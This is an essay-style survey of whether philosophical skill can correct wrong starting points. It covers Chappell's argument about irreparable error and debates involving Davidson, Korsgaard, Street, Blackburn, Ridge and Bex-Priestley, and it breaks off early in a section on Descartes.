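# Can philosophical expertise reach the truth from a wrong starting point?

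## Can skill in reasoning correct a wrong starting point?

Philosophical training aims to make people better at reasoning. Whether better reasoning also brings them closer to the truth is a separate question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Reasoning has to begin from something, and a person who begins from false beliefs and bad standards of evidence may reason very carefully and never discover that they are wrong.

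Suppose a man believes that nobody may ever break a promise. On his way to a lunch he has promised to attend, he finds an injured child and thinks he clearly ought to miss the lunch and take her to hospital. A friend who points out that these two views conflict gives him a reason, based on his own beliefs, to revise at least one of them. Now suppose a woman believes that the world came into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils, history books and memories of childhoods that never happened. If the friend shows her a fossil, she replies that it too is five minutes old and only looks ancient. She is wrong, but her beliefs don't contradict each other, so the friend can't point to anything she would have to accept as evidence against them.

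Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) argued in *Philosophical Pluralism and Modest Dogmatism* that many philosophical disputes resemble the woman's case more than the man's. In his view, the people on each side disagree because they started in different places, not because they blundered.

A worldview is a person's whole set of beliefs, values and standards of reasoning on fundamental matters. Starting points are the judgments and standards the person reasons from before philosophical reflection revises them. Coherence is the fit among a person's beliefs. In *Coherence*, Worsnip distinguishes two ways beliefs can fail to fit. Some clash by their form alone, since anyone who believes both a claim and its opposite is incoherent, whatever the claim is about. Others clash because of their content, as when someone believes that the cat has muddy paws and that it has not been outside. The promise-keeper's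 beliefs clash by form, but the woman's do not, and whether hers clash by content depends on whether an ancient-looking fossil really is evidence of an ancient world, which she denies. When philosophers call a worldview coherent, they mean at least that it is consistent, and usually that its parts also support one another.

Procedural rationality is reasoning without blunders from whatever starting points one has. Substantive rationality is having reasonable starting points and standards. Chappell (2018), in *Philosophical Expertise, Deference, and Intransigence*, applies this distinction to David Lewis, who held that for every way a world could be, some concrete universe is that way. Chappell regards Lewis as the better philosopher of the two but thinks his starting points on this subject were badly mistaken. On this view, Lewis was procedurally excellent but substantively irrational, which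 is very different from being irrational in the everyday sense.

Philosophical expertise is trained skill at finding inconsistencies, drawing distinctions, building arguments and noticing neglected options. Someone with all these skills can still argue from false premises. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, distinguishes strong from weak moral experts. A strong moral expert knows the correct moral position and reliably draws the right conclusions from it. A weak moral expert knows a range of positions that philosophers regard as possibly correct, and reliably works out what follows from them. Mintz-Woo thinks moral philosophers have a good claim to weak expertise but no special claim to strong expertise. A political scientist or a literary critic might hold the true position just as reliably, and nobody has a dependable way to tell which group does.

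### The argument

Chappell's reasoning runs in five steps:

1. Many worldviews are internally coherent, and they conflict with one another.
2. Philosophical argument works mainly by removing incoherence and by making people aware of possibilities they had neglected.
3. So philosophical expertise leads a person to the truth only if that person starts in roughly the right place.
4. So we may be irreparably mistaken, meaning that no amount of careful reasoning from our own starting points would correct the error.
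5. No neutral standard could show whether we are. A neutral standard is a test of views that every coherent person could accept without first giving up their own starting points.

The first three steps come from the 2018 discussion of Lewis, and the other two from 2021. Chappell still thinks coherence is worth the effort because it leaves "a chance at being right". A person with contradictory beliefs must be wrong about something, whereas a coherent worldview may be the true one. The size of that chance is a question for probability theory.

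### What each step rests on

If coherence means consistency, the claim that many worldviews are coherent is a claim of logic. To support it, a philosopher only has to describe two consistent worldviews that conflict, whether or not anyone holds them. According to Chappell's *Knowing What Matters* (2012), even Derek Parfit granted this for ethics, although he argued that actual people in ideal conditions would not disagree so deeply. A critic might answer that the woman who believes the world is five minutes old is not really coherent, because her beliefs don't support one another in the way good evidence supports a conclusion. But this answer builds a disputed standard of evidence into the definition of coherence, and she can reject that definition as easily as she rejected the fossil as evidence.

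The claim about how philosophical argument works is partly empirical, since it describes a practice and the skills people gain from it. Experiments can test whether trained philosophers judge cases better or only argue better. In the body of both posts, Chappell describes argument as a mixture of removing incoherence and revealing neglected possibilities, but in a reply to a reader of *Philosophical Expertise, Deference, and Intransigence* he says that increasing coherence is all that rational argument can do. This stronger claim leaves no room for the ability to see on reflection that certain claims are self-evidently true, which Parfit and some other philosophers have believed in. Chappell does not deny that people respond to such truths, but he thinks the response consists in being disposed to believe the right things. Such a disposition is one of a person's starting points, so people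 who lack it cannot count on arguing themselves into it.

This sort of argument aims at reflective equilibrium, a state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit each other. In the standard wide form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them, and theories from other fields, and may revise any judgment.

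Coherence requires people to avoid clashing beliefs, but it doesn't determine which belief they should give up. Worsnip notes that philosophers usually understand the requirement this way. The promise-keeper can restore coherence either by allowing exceptions to his rule or by keeping the rule and walking past the child.

So reasoning also depends on its starting points, and the argument depends heavily on what "roughly the right place" means. Chappell's 2018 post explains that a person's starting points are in the right vicinity when an ideally coherent version of that person's worldview would be correct. On that reading, the third step is close to true by definition, and the open question is how large the vicinity is. If nearly every starting point that people actually have leads to the same true worldview, the argument is sound and harmless. If only a few do, most careful thinkers end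 up wrong.

One reader of the post was hopeful. The reader pointed out that people form beliefs for many years before they meet academic philosophy, so their real starting points are much earlier. Faultless reasoning from those points would probably not drive people as far apart as philosophers now are. On this view, much of the disagreement would come from mistakes in reasoning. Another reader suspected that Lewis's strange conclusion might be the only consistent way to keep the ordinary judgments he shared with his critics. In that case, the critics would have started where he did and stopped too early. Chappell conceded that nobody can know in advance where ideal reflection will lead, but thought it much more likely that there are other consistent ways to keep those judgments.

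Computer models of belief revision and surveys of philosophers can inform this dispute, within limits. Chappell argues that widespread agreement would not prove philosophers reliable, because they might have had similar starting points.

Talk of a right place also assumes realism, the view that the truths of a subject do not depend on what anyone thinks or would think about them. Hardly anyone disputes realism about the age of the world, but many dispute it about ethics. The philosopher Sharon Street defends a form of constructivism on which moral truths are those that follow coherently from our own deepest practical commitments. On her view, a person who reasoned faultlessly from those commitments could not reach a moral outlook that was coherent but false, so no moral error would be irreparable.

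Chappell replies that constructivism undermines itself. It implies that a woman who coherently judged that she ought to torture people for no reason really ought to do so. Many realists judge that even she ought not to. If their judgment also survives scrutiny from where they stand, constructivism implies that it is true as well, and so contradicts itself. Street accepts the heavy burden this places on her, which is to show that realism cannot survive scrutiny from any possible agent's standpoint.

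In *Realism v Equilibrism about Philosophy*, Stoljar criticizes Helen Beebee's equilibrism, the proposal that the aim of philosophy is to place one's commitments in a coherent system. A philosopher with that aim need not count a coherent but false worldview as a failure, though having that aim does not make the worldview true.

If realism is true and some people start outside the vicinity, their error is irreparable. They can reason all their lives without making a mistake and still be wrong. Chappell allows that some non-rational process might by luck replace their bad starting points with good ones, though they could not coherently have recognised the change beforehand as an improvement.

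The final step, about neutral standards, also follows from logic. If a neutral standard could reveal the error, the mistaken person could accept the standard, apply it and discover the mistake, and careful reasoning would then have begun to correct it. An irreparable error is therefore one that no neutral standard can reveal. Such standards can still reveal lesser errors, and a test of consistency was enough to reveal the promise-keeper's. Chappell calls the hope for a more powerful test Cartesian, after René Descartes, and thinks it was never realistic.

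### Possible error, lack of proof and lack of knowledge

A reader of *Philosophical Pluralism and Modest Dogmatism* thought its argument led to scepticism. If luck decides who reaches the truth and nobody can tell who has, the reader reasoned, then doubt is the right attitude. This inference conflates the claims that we might be wrong, that we cannot prove we are right, and that we do not know.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* defines fallibilism as the thesis that no belief ever has conclusive justification. A fallibilist can consistently think that most of our beliefs are true. Fallibilism applies even to beliefs that could not have been false. Two and two must make four, but someone who learned the sum by rote from an unreliable teacher formed the belief in a way that sometimes produces false ones. This example is relevant to philosophy because many philosophers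 think its claims, like sums, are necessarily true or necessarily false.

Whether we can prove that we are right depends on what our audience will let us assume. In a passage that Chappell quotes, Parfit imagines a despot who demands that we show that a clock is correct without assuming anything about what the correct time is. We would fail even if the clock were right. *Skepticism, Rationality and Default Trust* (Chappell 2009) applies the same distinction to beliefs in general, separating whether a belief is justified from whether its holder can satisfy a sceptic.

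Saying that we don't know something goes much further than admitting we might be wrong about it. Someone who admits she might be wrong about torture can keep an open mind and still believe that torture is wrong. But to Chappell, "torture is wrong, but I don't know that it is" sounds hardly better than "torture is wrong, but I don't believe it". A reader objected that religious people do talk this way when they say that God exists and that one must take his existence on faith. But if Chappell is right that such statements are incoherent, a proof that we lack knowledge would oblige us to give up the beliefs themselves.

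The five steps yield such a proof only with an extra premise, perhaps that nobody knows what they might be wrong about, or that nobody knows what they cannot prove to a determined doubter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists are fallibilists, who deny that knowledge excludes all possibility of error, and fallibilists tend not to be sceptics. That majority may be shrinking. *Epistemic Fallibilism* cites Jessica Brown's 2018 finding that fallibilism was losing ground to infallibilist views, on which knowledge requires grounds that rule out error. An infallibilist who accepts Chappell's five steps has a harder time explaining how anyone knows anything in philosophy. Chappell rejects the demand for a proof that would persuade a doubter and instead recommends default trust, the policy of keeping one's considered judgments until there is a positive reason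 to think them mistaken.

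## Thought experiments about coherent people who are badly wrong

Chappell's argument works only if a person could reason without blunders and still be badly wrong. The woman who thinks the world is five minutes old is one example, but she is wrong about a fact that hardly anyone disputes. Philosophers have described others who are wrong about what to aim at, when their own pain matters, or how to learn from the past. Some philosophers reply that such people are impossible, and others that they are not mistaken. One theory of ethics even seems to imply that nobody can coherently suspect themselves of being such a person.

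### Caligula, the Tuesday man and the counter-inductivist

Allan Gibbard introduced the example of Caligula in a 1999 essay on the moral philosopher Christine Korsgaard. In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) quotes Gibbard's description of a man who "aims solely to maximise the suffering of others". Bex-Priestley adds that no change Caligula would regard as an improvement would lead him to give up his view that torture is the thing to do.

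Caligula knows that his victims feel pain much as he does and that they want him to stop. Someone who thought that other people's pain was a reason to stop would take these facts to count against torture, but Caligula thinks their pain is a reason to go on. A critic might ask whether other people should then torture him. He can agree that they have exactly the same reason he has and still try to keep them out, just as a chess player can agree that her opponent ought to attack her king and still defend it.

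Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares in advance about what will happen to him on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. Parfit ruled out factual mistakes. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that "Tuesday" is just a name in a conventional calendar.

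Followers of David Hume hold that a desire can't be true or false, so we can criticize it only when it depends on a false belief. On that view, the Tuesday man has a strange taste but makes no error. Parfit disagreed, because he thought there were reasons for wanting things as well as for believing them, and that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. The man becomes an example of false belief if we suppose that his opinions match his desires. Chappell imagines agents like this, who believe that pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter.

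When Tuesday arrives, Parfit's man minds the pain as much as anyone would and presumably regrets booking the operation. His attitudes on Monday and Tuesday therefore conflict. But people's attitudes often change from one day to the next, and he never believes two contradictory things at the same time.

The counter-inductivist expects the future to break the patterns of the past. The sun has risen every morning so far, so he expects it not to rise tomorrow. He can reason this way without inconsistency because he treats nature like a box from which balls are drawn and not put back. If the box starts with five black balls and five white ones, and the first four drawn are black, then one black and five white remain. The chance that the next ball is white has risen from one in two to five in six.

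He does have to choose his patterns carefully. No emerald that anyone has seen was blue, and none was red. If he expected both patterns to break, he would expect the next emerald to be blue all over and red all over. Ordinary reasoners have a similar problem. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. All the emeralds examined so far have been both green and grue, so a person who expected both patterns to continue past that date would also contradict herself.

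Suppose a friend tells the counter-inductivist that his method has failed every day of his life. He agrees, and takes the failures as a good sign, since by his standards a long record of failure makes a method likely to succeed next time. The friend may feel that this is cheating, but she also uses a rule to defend itself if she says that her own method will keep working because it has worked up to now. Chappell treats the preference for induction as part of substantive rationality, which means having the psychology that fits the objective facts about what is a reason for what. The counter-inductivist lacks that psychology, and he can't learn this from within his own outlook.

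### What the cases can establish

Each case is evidence that a certain outlook is possible, not that people who hold it are common. Bex-Priestley thinks an ideally coherent Caligula is possible, but says he has never met anyone he believes to be in that hopeless position.

The cases also don't show that our own views are like Caligula's. Parfit did try to connect his cases to ordinary life. Many people care less about a pain the further off it is. Parfit compared them with an imaginary man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months. He seems irrational, and his attitude is a cruder version of a very common one. But the resemblance only raises a suspicion that the common attitude is irrational too. Parfit thought a preference that weakens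 gradually with distance in time might be defensible, even though one with an arbitrary cut-off is not.

The cases also can't prove that the people in them are wrong. A philosopher can stipulate that Caligula is coherent, but readers rely on their own starting points when they judge that he is mistaken. If Caligula read about a coherent person who shrank from causing pain, he would conclude that she was wrong. Chappell accepts this symmetry and says that views like Caligula's are structurally sound but wrong in substance.

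A more basic worry is that the cases may not be possible at all. A few sentences about a man's aims leave out most of his worldview, and the missing details could contain a contradiction. Chappell invites readers who doubt that anyone could coherently favour pain to substitute a less extreme moral error. Donald Davidson and Korsgaard each gave a general reason to think that filling in the details would show some errors to be impossible.

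### Davidson's argument that most beliefs must be true

Davidson's argument in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) starts from the problem of understanding people whose language nobody has translated. Suppose a woman utters the same sentence whenever a rabbit runs past. An interpreter may guess that it means "there's a rabbit", but only by assuming that she believes a rabbit is there. If she might just as well believe that it is a teapot, the interpreter can't tell what her sentence means. The interpreter therefore has to assume that she is right about most things, which Davidson called the principle of charity. He thought this was unavoidable because we would have no grounds for saying that a creature had any beliefs if most of them seemed false.

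This yields only agreement between speaker and interpreter, and two people can agree on falsehoods. To get from agreement to truth, Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would cause the speaker to assent to any sentence. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If a person has beliefs, an interpreter could in principle find out what they are.
2. Any interpreter who does so must find that most of the person's beliefs are true by the interpreter's own standards.
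3. There could be an omniscient interpreter, and that interpreter's standards would be correct.
4. The omniscient interpreter would find that most of the person's beliefs are true.
5. So most of the person's beliefs are true.

Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in *Davidson's Theism?* (1985) that the conclusion doesn't follow. The fourth claim describes what would be true if an omniscient interpreter existed. To conclude anything about our actual beliefs, we would have to add that such an interpreter does exist, which explains the joke in their title. Similarly, if a perfect health inspector worked in every restaurant kitchen, every kitchen would be clean, but we can't conclude from this that the kitchens we have are clean.

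A defender of Davidson could answer that an inspector's visit changes a kitchen, whereas an interpreter only listens. If we add a silent interpreter to the world and leave everything else as it was, any belief that is true with the interpreter present was true before. A sceptic will not grant that everything else can stay as it was. If most of our beliefs are false, a world in which an omniscient interpreter finds them mostly true must differ from ours, either in what we believe or in what is the case. The defender has assumed that most of our beliefs are not false, which is the point at issue.

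Davidson also argued for his conclusion without appealing to omniscience. In the simplest cases, he thought, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. If rabbits regularly cause the woman's belief, it is a belief about rabbits, and it will usually be true. This argument is more promising, but it works best for beliefs about things people can see and touch.

Even if the argument succeeds completely, "most" leaves plenty of room for error. Caligula believes that knives cut, that people bleed, that Rome lies on the Tiber and that screaming usually indicates pain. He has many thousands of true beliefs like these and couldn't torture anyone effectively without them. His moral errors are terrible, but few by comparison. The Tuesday man likewise knows his calendar. Davidson later argued that interpreters must also find a speaker's values broadly intelligible, which makes it harder to claim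 that a character with a single monstrous aim is possible. But an interpreter who watched Caligula for a week would have little difficulty working out what he wanted.

Davidson's argument is a bigger problem for the counter-inductivist. If he applied his rule to everything, he would expect bread to poison him and the floor to give way. An interpreter who saw him eat breakfast and walk across the room would conclude that he expected neither. The argument therefore gives us some reason to doubt that someone could be a counter-inductivist about everything, but no reason to doubt that someone could reason this way about a limited subject, such as games of chance or the weather, while sharing our expectations about bread and floors.

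### Korsgaard on what agency commits us to

Korsgaard aims her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) at people like Caligula. Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons. Korsgaard holds that we find reasons in the descriptions under which we value ourselves, such as being a mother or a citizen. A person can give up any one of these roles but will always need some role, because that need comes from being human, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective animal that acts on reasons. She concludes that anyone who treats any of their reasons as binding is committed to valuing their own humanity.

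Korsgaard then has to show that valuing one's own humanity requires valuing everyone else's. She argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, are essentially public and can't have force for one person alone, so if my humanity gives rise to reasons, yours does too. On this view, Caligula's error would be reparable, because he contradicts himself whenever he thinks he has a reason to torture someone. Thinking he has any reasons at all commits him to valuing his victim.

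Caligula can resist at either stage. He may say that he values suffering and values his capacity to choose only as a means of producing it. Or he may grant that his humanity matters to him but deny that this gives him any reason to care about anyone else's. He locks the door because he understands that his victim has a reason to escape, but he can understand that reason without sharing it. To rule this out, Korsgaard needs a very strong claim about the publicity of reasons, and someone with Caligula's starting points has no obvious ground for accepting it.

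David Enoch raised a further difficulty in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if acting for reasons commits a person to morality, Caligula could describe himself as a "shmagent", a being who does everything an agent does except whatever creates that commitment. To show that he is mistaken, Korsgaard would have to show that he has a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent. The usual reply is that anyone who asks for reasons is already an agent. But that reply shows only that Caligula can't ask for reasons without becoming an agent, and he may not want to ask for them.

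Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, uses the name "optimistic rationalism" for the view that facts and thin, formal norms of rationality could settle every moral disagreement. He thinks the view is false and that at least some Kantians hold it. If they were right, Caligula would no longer be an example of irreparable error, but the counter-inductivist still would be, because his mistake isn't a moral one.

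### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible and denies that he is making a mistake. This follows from her constructivism, whose core idea, according to Schwartz and Velasco (2018), is that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. Korsgaard, also a constructivist, thinks that every possible standpoint leads to morality, but Street thinks that Caligula's gives him reason to torture people.

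Most readers find this hard to believe. To explain why, Street argues that characters like the Tuesday man look irrational mainly because philosophers describe them so thinly (*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, 2009). Chappell summarises and answers her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

Street begins with the man as Parfit described him, whose indifference to suffering on Tuesdays ends when Tuesday begins. On Monday he schemes to make sure that he suffers on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the scheme. It is almost as though a different person took over his body every Tuesday, so our discomfort may come from a suspicion that he is mistreating someone else.

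Street therefore imagines another character, Indy, who stays indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he is feeling it. Perhaps an odd evolutionary history gave him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals. He still has the sensation, but it doesn't distress him, so his willingness to schedule operations for Tuesdays looks sensible.

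Chappell replies that Street has changed the subject. Indy's detachment doesn't depend on any thought about what day it is. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His experience of pain on Tuesdays differs from his experience on other days, and he may care about this difference rather than the day itself. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, we have to keep the experience the same. So Chappell offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences, with intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If necessary, the machine would make him believe on Tuesday that it was Wednesday, so that he could not detach himself.

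If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, so his case doesn't help defend people who are. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent, and in Chappell's view he looks as irrational as Parfit's man did. This is a good objection to Street's attempt to make the case seem less strange. It is a weaker objection to constructivism itself, because Street can say that an Indy who chose Tuesday would be acting on his reasons, however odd we find them. Chappell's verdict rests on an intuition about irrationality, and Street's theory implies that such intuitions have no authority over someone who coherently lacks them.

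Chappell's charge that constructivism undermines itself also applies to Caligula and a coherent realist who judges that Caligula ought to stop, whatever Caligula values, so it doesn't depend on intuitions about Tuesdays. But Caligula's judgment and the realist's are both true only if the standpoint that matters is the judging person's.

Street could answer that the relevant standpoint is that of the person the judgment is about. Caligula's reasons then depend only on Caligula's values, and the realist is wrong about them. This removes the contradiction, but it allows a kind of error that constructivism was supposed to make impossible. The realist's normative belief is false, even though it is coherent and survives all the scrutiny she can give it.

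A third option is to make truth relative, so that "Caligula ought to stop" is true for the realist and false for Caligula. Lenman illustrates the problem with two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to open a boiled egg at the big end. If it is wrong relative to one and fine relative to the other, both can accept this, and it is hard to see what they were arguing about. The realist also meant that Caligula ought to stop, not that he ought to stop relative to her own values.

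This is why Street sets out to show that realism would fail under scrutiny from every possible standpoint. She can't just tell the realist that everyone ought to reject realism whether or not their own commitments lead there, because that "ought" would be a realist one. Chappell makes a similar point about Street's argument that a realist who trusts her own values is like someone who assumes she has won a lottery. If realists ought to accept that argument even though their own standards don't require it, then there is a mind-independent truth about what they ought to believe, which an argument against realism can't rely on.

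### Blackburn's quasi-realism and the possibility that I am wrong

Simon Blackburn tries to preserve nearly everything realists say about moral error without positing facts that moral judgments describe. He is an expressivist, which means he takes a moral judgment to be an attitude such as approval or disapproval, so someone who says that stealing is wrong expresses disapproval of stealing. The early expressivists concluded that moral claims are neither true nor false. In his quasi-realism, Blackburn tries to show that expressivists are entitled to speak of moral truth. If calling a claim true adds nothing to making the claim, then "it is true that stealing is wrong" expresses the same disapproval as "stealing is wrong". And someone who says that torture would be wrong even if everybody liked it disapproves of torture in those circumstances too.

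Self-doubt is harder to handle. When I think I might be wrong about whether the cat is on the mat, I think my belief may not match the facts. But an attitude of disapproval doesn't aim to match facts. Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, quotes Blackburn's own remark that expressions of moral fallibility are the "hardest context of all" for a view like his.

Blackburn's solution begins with qualities he admires in a thinker, such as information, sensitivity, imagination and coherence. He knows other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume he is any different. So when he worries that he is wrong about, say, eating meat, he is worrying that he would change his mind if he were better informed or more imaginative. On this account, a person's moral belief is mistaken if they would give it up after improving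 in these qualities.

Andy Egan thought that this explained ordinary doubt well but failed to explain fundamental moral error. He calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead him to give it up. A fundamental error is a moral belief that is both stable and mistaken, so it is a moral case of irreparable error. In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Egan concluded that quasi-realism commits each of us to thinking that he can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though other people can.

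Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, noticed that this definition is ambiguous. Suppose a woman now thinks that only more information could improve her moral views. Reading widely persuades her that sympathy matters too, and as she becomes more sympathetic she drops one of her old opinions. The growth in sympathy is an improvement by the standards she would have when it happened, but not by the standards she has now. Ridge thinks we should judge each change by the standards the person has at that stage, because only a belief that is stable in this sense leaves its owner no rational way to abandon it.

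Egan's argument then goes like this:

1. On Blackburn's account, a moral belief of mine is mistaken only if some improving change would lead me to abandon it.
2. If the belief is stable, no improving change would lead me to abandon it.
3. So none of my moral beliefs can be both stable and mistaken, and I know this in advance of any inquiry into what I am like.
4. Other people's beliefs can be both. Caligula's approval of torture would survive every change that *he* would call an improvement, and I judge it to be false by *my* standards.
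5. So I have a guarantee against a kind of error to which other people are open.

This is the smugness Blackburn wanted to avoid. It also seems unstable because, as Ridge observes, anyone else who accepts quasi-realism will infer that they have the same special guarantee. Parfit and T. M. Scanlon thought a version of the objection was especially damaging to expressivism.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had failed to distinguish changes that are improvements from changes that a person would regard as improvements. Blackburn accepts that a moral belief is true if nothing that really is an improvement would undermine it. He denies that it is true if nothing he would *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it, since he may be bad at recognising improvements. His own moral beliefs, like anyone else's, can therefore be stable and false. Ridge agrees that Egan's original wording does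 not consistently separate the two kinds of change.

Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that this reply doesn't go far enough. Expressivists explain what a moral sentence means by describing the state of mind it expresses, so Blackburn has to describe the state of mind of someone who says, "My belief is stable, but it might be mistaken." On Blackburn's account, to think that my belief might be mistaken is to approve of certain changes in myself and to think that they might overturn it. But the changes I approve of are the ones I regard as improvements, and calling the belief stable means that no such change would overturn it. According to Köhler, the thought is therefore inconsistent. This conflict doesn't arise when I think about Caligula, because I don't approve of the changes he would approve of.

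Köhler's objection seems partly right. Blackburn can state the distinction between real and apparent improvements, but he still seems to need to explain, in terms of attitudes, how someone could apply it to herself while judging her own belief stable.

#### Ridge's reply

Ridge argues that Köhler's two thoughts are consistent. I believe that my pen would fall if I dropped it. I also admit that I might drop it and see it stay in the air, since I haven't completely ruled out a world in which a fairy holds it up. The belief is about situations much like the actual one, while the admission covers every possibility to which I give any probability. Similarly, I can believe that my view of pleasure would survive all improvements and still admit that it might not. Ridge thinks we express this kind of admission when we say that we might be fundamentally mistaken.

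A critic can strengthen the objection by replacing "would" with "could". A belief is hyper-stable if no possible series of improvements could overturn it. Someone certain that her belief was hyper-stable could not consistently add that it might be wrong. Ridge accepts this but says the fault is hers, because nobody should be so certain of a substantive moral belief. He is very confident that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, but several able philosophers have argued that nothing is good at all, and he thinks it would be arrogant to give their arguments no weight. On his view, an expressivist who is smug in Egan's sense was already smug for other reasons.

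The reply assumes that expressivists can explain what it is to be more or less confident in a moral claim, but Ridge doesn't supply a theory of this. Michael Smith has argued that expressivists can't explain it, because a desire-like attitude has strength but no separate feature that corresponds to certainty. Ridge acknowledges that he is reducing two problems to one.

#### Bex-Priestley's conditional

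Bex-Priestley thinks that Ridge hasn't solved the central problem. Ridge lets me say that my belief is probably stable and might be mistaken, but the doubt I express is about whether the belief is stable. I still can't entertain the possibility that it is both stable and false. The difficulty also arises for people who aren't overconfident. Even if I have no idea that one of my beliefs is stable, I can ask what would follow if it were. According to Bex-Priestley, an expressivist must answer that it would then be true. No realist would accept this claim that, necessarily, if a judgment of mine is stable, it is true. Bex-Priestley calls it the Anti-Realist Conditional.

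Ridge had considered a related objection about what I should say of a future self whose belief has become hyper-stable. He answered that I would judge that self dogmatic by my present standards. This answer works for a hypothetical person with worse standards than mine, but it doesn't apply to Bex-Priestley's example, which involves no change of standards.

If Bex-Priestley is right, the expressivist has three options. The first is to hope that everyone's inquiries would eventually converge, so that nobody, including Caligula, has a stable false belief. The second is to say that Caligula's stable beliefs are true for him. The third, which Bex-Priestley prefers, is to accept the asymmetry. Bex-Priestley can't bring himself to think Caligula is right, so he concludes that Caligula is cut off from the moral truth and that he, Bex-Priestley, can't be.

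He doesn't think this makes him arrogant. He believes that any of his moral opinions may be false and that many people are better at ethics than he is. He also believes that the people he has met can reach the truth as well as he can, though he had to learn this from experience. The only thing he can't coherently believe is that his mistakes are beyond correction. He regards this as an advantage over realism, because a realist has to explain why Caligula's faculties are the defective ones, whereas an expressivist thinks so "because we must".

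This last point is weaker than it looks, because Caligula could reason in the same way if he became an expressivist. He too would be unable to think of himself as cut off from the truth, and he would conclude that we were. Bex-Priestley says that he has access to the moral truth because he has the qualities of a decent inquirer, which Caligula lacks. That may be so, but Caligula has his own view of what makes a good inquirer. Someone's inability to doubt something coherently is a fact about their attitudes, and by itself gives an onlooker no reason to think they are right.

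#### Other ways to live with the asymmetry

Lenman approaches the matter through the everyday vice of smugness. He places moral humility between dogmatism and a spineless lack of confidence, and thinks it is mainly useful in conversations between people who must live together. Expressivists can show as much humility in these conversations as they expect from others, and Lenman thinks this is enough to ease the worry. He cheerfully admits to being "pretty smug" about his conviction that torture is wrong. He also admits that history is full of people who were equally confident of moral beliefs he rejects.

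Gamester considers the replies by Blackburn, Lenman, Ridge and Bex-Priestley inadequate. He proposes that when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it is indeterminate which is correct, so neither party is privileged over the other. The proposal is attractive for disputes among people we respect, but it covers Caligula only if his outlook counts as reasonable, and most of us would say it doesn't.

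Street's argument, as Lenman reports it, gives quasi-realists a reason not to try too hard to make room for irreparable error in their own case. She argues that the more successfully they imitate realism, the more they expose themselves to the sceptical objection that evolution shaped our moral attitudes without regard to any truth independent of them. Gibbard answers that a quasi-realist need only imitate a "tempered" realism, which has standards for when to trust a moral judgment but doesn't treat our judgments as instruments for detecting separate facts. This may be all that ordinary moral discussion needs, but it gives up part of what realists mean when they say that we could all be wrong.

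### Which premises survive

The table sets out what each view implies about ethics. In the last column, "I" is anyone who accepts the view.

| View | Can coherent moral outlooks conflict? | Can someone else be irreparably wrong? | Can I be irreparably wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Davidson | Yes, against a background of agreement | Yes, on limited matters | Yes, on limited matters |
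| Korsgaard | Not about basic morality | Not about basic morality | Not about basic morality |
| Street | Yes | Not about their own reasons | Not about my own reasons |
| Blackburn | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he can say what this thought amounts to |
| Ridge | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless I am certain that nothing could change my mind |
| Bex-Priestley | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Korsgaard rejects Chappell's first premise, that coherent worldviews conflict, and only for basic morality. All of these philosophers can accept that arguments work mainly by removing incoherence. If Korsgaard is right, removing incoherence achieves much more than Chappell expects.

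The third premise, that expertise leads to the truth only from roughly the right starting place, is true on every view but less troubling on some of them. Korsgaard thinks every agent already starts in the right place on basic morality. Street thinks each person's starting place is the right one for determining that person's own reasons. Bex-Priestley has to assume that his own starting place is good enough, but he can think that Caligula's isn't. So in ethics, the claims about irreparable error and the lack of a neutral standard hold on realism and on Davidson's view. On Bex-Priestley's view, they hold only of other people. Blackburn and Ridge can apply them to themselves if they can fill the gaps in their accounts of doubt.

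Korsgaard, Street and the quasi-realists offer a coherent person much less protection from error outside ethics. Suppose Street's theory applies to reasons for belief, so that a man who expects a coin to land tails *because* it has just landed heads ten times is following the standards that are correct for him. If the coin is biased towards heads, he will still lose most of his bets, and he will take every loss as a further reason to bet on tails.

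## Descartes and the search for a neutral standard

The man who keeps betting on tails would stop if someone could show him, by a test he already accepted, that his method was bad. René Descartes (1596–1650) thought philosophy could give everyone such a test. His *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) describes a method that would lead every careful reader to the same certainties, whatever opinions they began with. He wrote the book in the first person so that readers would go through the reasoning themselves instead of taking his word for it.

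### What Descartes wanted

Descartes sought a very demanding kind of certainty. He wrote that a person has mere conviction as long as some reason remains that might lead her to doubt, and that she has knowledge in the strict sense only when her reason for believing is so strong that no stronger reason could ever shake it.

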